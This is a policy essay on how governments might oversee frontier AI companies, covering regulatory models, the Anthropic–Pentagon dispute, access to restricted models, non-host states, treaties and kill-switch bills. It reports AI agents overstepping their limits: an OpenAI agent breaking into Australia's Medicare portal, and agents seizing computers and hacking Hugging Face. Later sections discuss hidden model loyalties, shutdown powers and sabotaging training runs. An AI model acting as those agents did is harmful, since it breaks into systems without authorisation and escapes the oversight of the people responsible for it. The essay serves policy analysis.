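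The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and it can ground a whole fleet. A similar system for AI would let a government block a model's release or withdraw the model later. But the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. It did so with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to rely on the company's staff, because few other people understand the newest models.

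FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, and a government agency oversees it. A similar body for AI could hire experts at industry salaries and update its rules quickly as the technology changes. But there are thousands of brokers and only a handful of frontier AI companies. If two or three companies provided most of the money, the regulator would find it hard to stop one of them.

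The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It is the only one of the three models that deals with rivalry between states. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need something similar one day, and his recorded position has not changed since. The IAEA can report a violation but can't stop one by force. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

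Inspectors also know what to count in a nuclear plant. An AI inspector who counted chips would miss an advance in algorithms.

The companies made a more specific offer in September. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on the 12th, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord later that month.

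The promise of embedded evaluators comes closer than any earlier one to letting outsiders see internal models. If the evaluators can watch a model during training, they could notice an acceleration or a plot months before government testers received the finished model. But they are independent researchers, not officials, so the government would learn what they found only if the company let them report it or the law required them to.

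METR had such access in its autumn investigation at Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei's essay. The investigation produced the best public estimate of how fast the company is accelerating, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not public. The new pledge will mean more if evaluators can take an urgent warning to the government without asking permission, and if a company can't dismiss them for finding something embarrassing. Otherwise, a chief executive who was planning to misuse the model could end the arrangement.

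### Can a company set terms for the state?

Thompson thinks the Pentagon dispute follows from what Amodei says about AI. In January Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson argues that if AI is that important, a company that controls it is building a source of power that could rival the US military, and that no state will tolerate this. He expects the government to destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company lets the president and Congress decide how its models are used. He says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, but he does think elected leaders should make these decisions.

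The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state must be able to defeat any private force on its territory, or it can't make laws or protect anyone. Americans, for example, may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If one company controlled an obedient superintelligence, Smith writes, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth" with or without the title. He concludes that any government will try to take some control of frontier AI once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

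Both arguments are convincing about a system that could defeat an army, but much less so about the contract that Anthropic refused to change. Thompson himself says that today's models "obviously" don't rival the US military, and Amodei's comparison was about selling chips to a hostile state, not about who should control Claude. A company's refusal gives it a veto over the state only if nobody else can supply what it has, and when Amodei refused two uses, the Pentagon had a deal with a competitor by the next day.

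Smith's comparison also supports measures short of full government control. Private companies build fighter jets and missiles, and private contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories, though the government owns both the laboratories and the warheads. The government keeps its monopoly on force through licences, inspections and limits on who may buy. Smith asks why the government doesn't regulate AI agents like other weapons, which it could do without dictating the terms of every sale.

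Ball also wrote about the dispute, though not in direct reply to Thompson or Smith. He agrees with the Pentagon that private companies should probably not set policy for the military through contracts, but he points out that military contracts contain many restrictions. A satellite company may forbid the use of its equipment in certain countries, and a jet's maker may certify it only for certain conditions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles the jet maker's restriction, because Anthropic said its product wasn't reliable enough. Its limit on surveillance is closer to policy. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had agreed to these terms.

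Ball thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and told other contractors not to accept such limits. Instead it threatened to ruin a company for refusing its terms, which he sees as an attack on private property. Investors and foreign customers would wonder whether the government might do the same to any other American AI company. He noted that the government had not applied the label to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. He also warned against equating government control with control by the people.

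Ball has the better argument about what happened in February, because the Pentagon could have ended its dependence on Anthropic by buying from another company and had no need to threaten Anthropic's other business. Thompson and Smith are more persuasive about the future that Amodei predicts, since the right to cancel a contract would not protect the government from a company whose AI could overpower the army. But their argument supports passing laws and starting inspections before a company has such an AI, and it is not a reason to trust whichever official ends up in control.

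If the companies' forecasts are right, the February dispute was about a fairly minor kind of access. The two limits concerned what soldiers and officials could do with a product Anthropic had already sold them. The government would not have learned what Anthropic was building next under either side's position.

### Hype and regulatory capture

If AI companies exaggerate the power of their products, governments may be worrying about marketing claims. Warnings can attract investors, customers and staff. Anthropic's warnings did not stop it from raising $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, the largest sum ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. How much weight a warning deserves depends partly on how much giving it harms the company.

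Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If warnings are good publicity, and companies issue them for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, a warning should raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If warnings instead cost companies so much business that they issue them for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a warning should raise the estimate to 60%.

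Anthropic says its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that it gave up several hundred million by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. These self-reported losses are better evidence that it means what it says about surveillance and China than that AI could overthrow a state. Its decision to limit Mythos to about 50 companies is more relevant because it concerned a dangerous ability. But if Anthropic was short of computing power, as some officials suspected, the limit may have cost the company less than it seems.

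During the dispute, Amodei also told the Pentagon, the world's largest military customer, that his models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. That is hard to explain as hype, because a company interested only in making its product sound powerful would have had no reason to say it.

Outside evidence is a better test of companies' warnings about AI than guesses about their motives. The charge of hype mostly fails for hacking, because the UK AI Security Institute measured large gains in AI's hacking ability, and an administration that had mocked such fears revived testing after seeing what Mythos could do. The charge is stronger against predictions about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. Some of those predictions come from people who don't sell AI, but a company's forecast deserves little extra weight just because the company makes the product.

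AI companies' talk of danger has also given the government arguments against them. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 10 November a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until this spring, has said that such talk invites nationalisation. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gave a similar warning to technology companies that expect to replace office workers and also refuse to help the military. If companies were exaggerating the danger to sell software, they would risk a government takeover.

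Sacks has also accused companies of spreading fear as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies might welcome expensive rules because they can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a small rival. Thompson adds that Anthropic has opposed open-weight models, which compete with the access it sells. Amodei would presumably answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its developer publishes the weights, which is true and also favors his business.

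Other critics accuse OpenAI of wanting too little regulation, and called its April policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). Both charges could be true if the industry asks for regulation in general but resists any rule that would slow it down. Most of what the companies have promised governments so far is voluntary, which gives this suspicion some support. But voluntary testing is a poor way to keep out competitors, since it places no burden on companies that don't sign up.

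The details of the laws that companies support would be better evidence of their motives. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would hurt small companies most. A law that gave government inspectors access to only the most capable internal models would mostly burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would barely affect start-ups. If those three companies supported such a law, and kept supporting it after inspectors had delayed one of their own models, it would be hard to accuse them of seeking regulatory capture.

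## What would it mean for countries that host no leading AI company?

Most governments have no legal power over any frontier AI company. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could threaten to use American law to take what it wanted. In the same position, Australia or Brazil could have done little more than stop buying Claude.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls a country that hosts no leading AI company an AI middle power if it still has some influence. Such a country can't regulate a model during development, but its market, regional standing or rules give it some say over how companies deploy the model and what they must prove about it. Many smaller countries lack this influence. Britain is an odd case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

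### What a non-host state can reach

A country that hosts no leading AI company can inspect products sold within its borders, but it has no right to see the internal models behind them. It can also tax local sales, though the host state may retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

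Regulators can also ban a product, but an AI agent running in Texas can still attack a hospital in a country where it is banned. Police can seize machines in a datacentre on their own soil, but that stops only the copies running there. To stop the rest, the government would have to ask the host state for help, which won't work if the host is unfriendly, is itself the attacker, or has lost control.

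Many countries have lived with a similar dependence for decades, because they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. But they know who can order a launch, and they can't be as sure who, if anyone, would control a superintelligence.

### Two fears that pull apart

A country without a leading AI company has reason to fear both the spread of dangerous AI and its concentration. If many people can get it, a hostile neighbour, a militia or a criminal gang may use it against the state. If only one or two countries or a few companies have it, they may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states, which allows a small country to refuse a large one.

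Most measures against one of these dangers make the other worse. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit proliferation by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and having companies screen out malicious users. They argue, correctly, that all nations share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists. But each measure also gives the countries and companies that already have the technology more control over it.

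In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says open-weight models may within a year become so capable that publishing them is like handing a weapon to billions of people. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he proposes that manufacturers build into chips a safety lock that users can't remove. A country that bought such chips would be safer from its neighbours. But if the lock could block whatever its designers chose, the country would also have given a foreign government or company power over its computers.

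The conflict is weaker for defensive uses. A company can let a foreign power station use its model to search the station's software for flaws without handing over the weights, which could be used as a weapon. This gives the station some protection, but the company or its government can withdraw access at any time.

### Theft and the ability to stop

Christiano thinks companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Suppose a company finds that its newest model is dangerous and decides not to release it. He told Patel there was "a good chance" that the model or the methods that produced it would leak or be stolen during such a delay. A rival could then carry on even if the company stopped. In his lectures, Christiano therefore argued for slowing down now, so that developers can still slow down later, when it matters more (Christiano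 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Good security is hard to add quickly. In 2024 RAND researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and described five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. Protecting the weights is only part of the task, because an engineer who changes employers can take research ideas that help build new models rather than just copy an existing one.

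Mowshowitz agrees about theft, but he thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts, even if the leading American companies paused for a substantial period. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view from Daniel Kokotajlo, who says Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If they are right, much of the case against pausing rests on the risk of theft, which money and effort can reduce.

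If a frontier model were stolen, both superpowers would probably have it and neither would dare to stop developing AI. A country without a leading AI company would gain nothing from the theft, since it would lack the chips to make much use of a copy even if it obtained one. It therefore has a strong interest in American companies guarding their models well. But stronger security usually means that fewer people see the models and the machines are more isolated, so outsiders would also learn less about what the companies were building.

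### How long a dangerous ability stays exclusive

Countries can get capable models without stealing them, because some companies publish their models' weights. Epoch AI estimated this year that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese companies publish their best models, so China's lag and the open-weight lag are closely related.

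Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put comparable hacking ability in open models between August and November. Most foreign organisations that received Mythos got it on 2 June, which would leave them roughly two to five months to find and fix their security flaws. Anthropic gave a longer estimate in June, saying that other companies could release models of this class in 6 to 12 months, without safeguards against misuse, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*.

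In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could compromise the Firefox browser. Mythos had earlier found 271 flaws in Firefox. The GLM 5.3 result is roughly what one would expect from a seven-month lag, though compromising one browser doesn't show that the model is equal to Mythos.

A few months is very little time for a utility that takes years to install a software fix. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between somebody detecting a flaw and somebody exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

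Faster research could shorten this period or lengthen it. Suppose a dangerous ability is one year of normal progress beyond the best closed model, and the leading company doubles its research speed, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has. The leader then reaches the ability in 6 months instead of 12. If open-weight developers start four months behind and continue at normal speed, they need 16 months, so the ability stays exclusive for 10 months. The table shows how the answer changes if they speed up too.

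| Who speeds up | Months exclusive, starting from a 4-month lag | Months exclusive, starting from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 7 |
| The leader and open-weight developers, at the same time | 2 | 3.5 |
| The leader now, and open-weight developers once their own models are good enough | 4 | 7 |
| Only the leader | 10 | 13 |

If everyone speeds up together, hospitals and ministries have half as long to prepare, and dangerous abilities arrive twice as often. If only the leader speeds up, hospitals and ministries have longer, but one company and its government are the only ones with the ability for most of a year. In the third case, the delay before an open model arrives stays the same but covers more progress, so defenders face a bigger jump when it does arrive.

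It is hard to say which case is most likely. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were internal, which favours the leader. But open-weight developers can use commercial models in their own research, and those models are improving too. The estimates of these lags also depend on the tests used, and an open model that does well on benchmarks may be less useful to a real attacker. If analysts count from the day a closed model goes on sale, they leave out any months when only its maker had it.

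Open-weight models give a non-host state a capable system that it can run on its own machines and that nobody can switch off, but the state still depends on a foreign government for the next one. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer describes open-weight models as a geopolitical position for China. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face build on Chinese originals. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind, and that it would then stop releasing models openly rather than share what had happened. Countries that had relied on Chinese models would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those would quickly fall behind newer models.

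### Who was allowed to use the restricted models

During 2026 American companies and officials repeatedly changed their minds about who outside the United States could use or test the strongest models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, most of them American |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
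| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations, two weeks after a US order had suspended access |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | American organisations only |
| Before its September release | GPT-6 Astra | The UK AI Security Institute, for testing |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House reportedly asked the companies to keep them from British testers until US officials had tested them |
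| October | Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models | The British institute, for testing |
| 30 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Verified American public-sector security teams |

The June expansion was the most generous. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* cites a Financial Times list that included Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, several European countries, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic chose the organisations after working with the US government and others, and each had to meet its security requirements.

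Anthropic gave Mythos to particular organisations, many of which run infrastructure or maintain widely used software, so headlines about countries "gaining access" overstated what happened. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't name the Indian organisations. Nothing in the announced terms gave the Indian government a right to choose the users, see what they found or keep the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Setting priorities by the number of people affected is sensible, but it would put a country of five million people that runs its tax system on custom-built software far down the list.

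The US government soon showed that it could override a company's promises. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department letter let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5, but only to approved partners. In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026), a source said the partners included many of the largest American companies. In September the head of the British institute told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

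Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official explained the September request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This is reasonable from Washington's point of view, but it meant that the British could not use the models to check their own systems in the meantime.

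Britain regained access to safety-test the latest AI models in October, after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. One reason to want it back was that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential flaws, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The arrangement still rests on voluntary agreements with the companies, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains. Asked whether it would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

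The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, has again gone to Americans first. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announces access through a part of Amazon's cloud built for US government work. Britain lost access for weeks despite having one of the closest intelligence relationships with the United States and the best-funded public testing agency in the world, so countries with neither should expect worse terms.

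### What Australia did after an intrusion

Australia had a different problem. On 19 June, an agent from the American company OpenAI broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, when it wrote to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September.

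OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have found out by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to tell people sooner. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so many other victims may also have been unaware.

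Existing law gave Australia few ways to respond. The agent had apparently broken no Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. Head Topics reports that Australia will set mandatory safety and security standards and create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. Companies will have to report incidents within a fixed time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

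The review also proposed a crime of failing to prevent harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a company would commit the offence if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm, which suits cases where an AI agent acts without instructions. But Australia would need American help to arrest an executive in San Francisco.

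A parliamentary committee running a separate inquiry had already written to Albanese in October. It wanted independent auditors inside the companies and early access to new models for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that any company would have to grant this access to train frontier models in Australia. The committee also suggested reserving some of the computing capacity for national security and university research.

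This condition makes good use of Australia's land, energy and stable government. Australia can't force a laboratory in California to give it access, but a company that trains a model in Australia puts part of its work under Australian law. A company that dislikes the condition can train elsewhere, so Australia could demand much more if several other attractive locations made the same demands.

Foreign Minister Penny Wong made AI part of Australia's foreign policy in a speech to the Senate on 24 November. She promised mandatory protections covering "every frontier AI company that operates in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*. She said the race to develop frontier AI should not "reward speed over prudence" and pointed to Australia's earlier work on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety.

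The comparison with online safety law is partly encouraging. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from the main social media platforms, and American companies closed accounts to comply because they wanted to keep their other Australian users. A reporting law can work in the same way on a company that sells in Australia and knows what its agents have done. It would do little about a stolen model, or about an agent whose developer takes two months to discover the break-in. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that the main laws are due only in 2027, and the one-year period of Christiano's risk could end before a regulator is staffed.

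### Buying, building and bargaining

Buying access is the quickest way for a country with no leading AI company to protect itself, and the British pilots suggest that it works. A government can reduce the risk of losing service by using several suppliers and keeping a good open-weight model ready on its own machines. But if all the suppliers are American, the US government could cut off access to all of them with one order. The open model would then keep basic work going at a lower standard.

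Building a frontier model would remove this dependence, at enormous cost. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that China has stayed close only with the help of American chips. A middle power would start much further back. A group of countries could pool their money, as several European countries did to build Airbus, but Airbus took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. A joint project would also add another frontier developer that could lose control of its models or have them stolen.

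A smaller programme makes more sense for most countries. They can train people to test models, run open models securely and notice when an agent breaks into a government portal. Even this needs staff, and the head of the Australian Computer Society warned after Wong's speech that Australia's technology workforce was shrinking just as the country prepared to host very valuable computers.

A few non-host states have a stronger position because the host states need what they make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory they use. Together, these governments could demand inspections or guaranteed access in return for continued supply.

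They would find it hard to use this power in an emergency. Datacentres keep running when deliveries stop, so an embargo would barely affect an intelligence explosion that took a few months on existing chips. All three also depend for their security on the United States, which could offer any of them a separate deal. Hendrycks and colleagues advise countries to make AI chips at home, partly because of the danger to Taiwan. The more chips the United States makes at home, the less leverage Taiwan will have. Taiwan would therefore do best to use its leverage early, in exchange for something lasting, such as a permanent right to inspect.

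In 2025, the AI company Conjecture modelled the prospects of a middle power that can neither win the AI race nor stop it, and found them bleak. Such a country has to hope that a friendly superpower wins without a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects the middle power's independence when nothing forces it to. If each of these has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is only 34%. But Conjecture was modelling AI strong enough to give one side overwhelming power. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a loyal ally with good commercial access might do quite well.

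### A treaty led by two countries

A treaty could address both fears, because it would limit what the leading countries build and what everyone else can get. Non-host states also have the most to gain from one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares what a country can expect from racing and from a moratorium on superintelligence, and a simple version of that comparison shows why.

Suppose a host government scores a moratorium at 0, victory in the race at +50 and a loss of control at −100, and ignores the possibility that its rival wins. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing is worth 50(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, so the government should prefer to race until *q* reaches about 33%. An ally that expects only +10 from the same victory should want a moratorium once *q* passes 9%. A country that expects to be worse off under the winner should want a moratorium at any level of risk. The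 scores are invented, but the order of risk tolerance would be the same as long as the host gained more from winning than its ally did.

Non-host states would have limited influence over the treaties that researchers have drafted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an agreement led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI development might join the council later. A smaller council would decide faster, and no agreement could work without these two countries. But the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have a good argument for a seat from the start, because inspectors would need to know where the chips went.

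*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. Violators might face sanctions or even the destruction of their AI infrastructure. The speaker compares the proposal with earlier arms control and admits that verification is difficult, partly because dangerous and harmless work can look alike. The IAEA-type body that Altman has favoured since 2023 would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

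Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty between the United States and China is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it and nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. The political obstacle in the Senate could disappear after a disaster. Other countries could help with verification by paying for research and by opening their own datacentres to trial inspections, which they can do without anyone's permission.

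Britain and Australia are trying diplomacy. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global AI standards and to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency. Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology. ABC Color's *Australia busca mayor autonomía estratégica* (2026) reports that Wong wants middle powers such as India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea to coordinate more, so that Washington and Beijing don't decide the region's future alone. But she rejected any move away from the United States, Australia's main security partner, which makes it difficult for Australia to put pressure on Washington.

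### Sabotage between states

Hendrycks and colleagues think states may restrain one another without a treaty. If one country tries to build AI that would dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, at first covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and in the extreme by bombing a datacentre. Every country knows this, and this deters them from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

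The idea has strengths. Datacentres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and a rival has a strong motive to act whether it fears that the project will succeed or that its makers will lose control of it. If it worked, non-host states would benefit without doing anything.

The main criticism is that rivals can't tell when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other, and a breakthrough in algorithms may not require a new building. A state that waits for certainty may act only after the dangerous system exists and somebody has copied it elsewhere.

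A state that acts on weaker evidence will often be wrong. Suppose one of the 20 large AI projects in a year is dangerous. A rival's intelligence service has an 80% chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about each of the others. On average it will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms will be false. Sabotage based on these alarms would mostly hit harmless projects, and each attack could start a war.

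Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They list watching rival projects and agreeing on thresholds for escalation among the hard problems that technology alone won't solve, and they recommend more openness about datacentres. But a country willing to let rivals look inside its datacentres is already part of the way to an inspection treaty. Their historical example is also discouraging. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it let China test a bomb in 1964, even though it knew much more clearly what to look for than anyone does with AI.

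Few non-host states could make such a threat themselves. A country that bombed an American datacentre would lose the war that followed, and a hacking operation against an AI company would have to get past the company's own AI. But other countries' attacks could still harm non-host states. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest placing AI infrastructure far from cities, so that an attack on it would kill fewer people. Some of the most suitable empty land, with plenty of energy, is in countries such as Australia. Australia's home affairs minister and the head of its domestic intelligence agency have already warned that foreign states could exploit datacentres there. A government that attracts a frontier company's training runs to gain some influence over them may also make its own territory a target.

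## What could host governments do, and what would that risk?

The United States and China can order a frontier AI company to stop, and can send in the police if it refuses. The public argument about how to use that power is mostly American. It is hard to settle because a power strong enough to restrain a company that might overpower the state could also help a president overpower everyone else. The best measures would reduce the danger from companies without adding to the danger from a president.

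### Promises and a task force

President Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September 2026 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to four layers of control: it monitors its models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the results.

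The Accord gives officials no new powers, so it wouldn't help a president who wanted to rule alone. It also does little to restrain a company. The government doesn't choose the auditor or set a standard test, and the results go to the company's own directors, who may struggle to control a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The Accord concentrates on models that break into systems in unintended ways, so a chief executive who told a model to break in might not trigger any of the controls.

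On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would be a real improvement on the Accord. But the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. If companies reported only to the White House, the president would know more about frontier AI than the people whose job is to check him.

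### Duties to report and powers to stop

Congress could make promises like these binding. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require frontier developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore stop a developer from using a model it had not released, which a veto on release alone would not allow.

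Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lauren Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that it would make developers of the most powerful systems keep a way to shut them down. The homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence could step in if a system was causing harm. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion shows how little some people understand the technology, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist a shutdown. He prefers mandatory monitoring. The July agents did seize computers, but OpenAI shut them down once it had noticed them and found the running copies. Gates is therefore right that monitoring comes first, though a switch would be easier for companies to build now than during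 a crisis.

Reporting duties work well against both dangers if the reports go to Congress as well as the president. Emergency orders are riskier because the president can fire all three officials in the Kill Switch Act, so he could use such orders to shut down a company that had annoyed him. A judge has already found that officials used a security power to punish Anthropic. It would help if orders lapsed after 14 days unless a court extended them, because officials could still act within hours but would soon have to produce evidence.

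The wording of these laws could also exclude some coups. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. A bloodless coup might not meet either threshold.

Other bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. This would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, without giving a president any new power. Lawsuits would be much weaker protection against a takeover, because a government that had lost control could hardly collect damages.

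### Sharing the best models and checking whom they obey

Cotra makes two proposals on Planned Obsolescence for stopping a company from gaining power that nobody can check. The first is to require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. No company could then spend months secretly using a model far ahead of everyone else's, and officials and journalists could see what the best AI can do.

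But the rule would make companies sell access to dangerous abilities as soon as they started using them. Under it, Anthropic could not have limited Mythos to about 50 organisations while they repaired their software. If the law allowed safety filters on the public version, a company's own staff could still use the unfiltered one. A company might also run a million copies for itself and sell only enough computing time to run 10,000. Its customers would know what the model could do but could not use it on the same scale.

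Forethought suggests a narrower version, in which companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions. It also wants both the executive and the legislature to have their own technical experts. Congress could use AI as good as the president's to look for illegal orders or hidden flaws in his system. This seems better than selling to everyone, though each additional institution is another place where a spy could steal the model.

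Cotra's second proposal is to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Few other measures would restrain a chief executive and a president equally. A model that refused to help with an illegal order would provide some of the protection that soldiers and officials might have provided by refusing it. That protection would be weaker against a ruler who could change the law, or in a constitutional crisis.

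A model could seem law-abiding and still have a hidden loyalty, so both of Cotra's proposals need an outside body to check that companies comply. Forethought proposes that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. It also proposes that companies design their security to stop their own senior executives from tampering, which most companies' security is not built to do.

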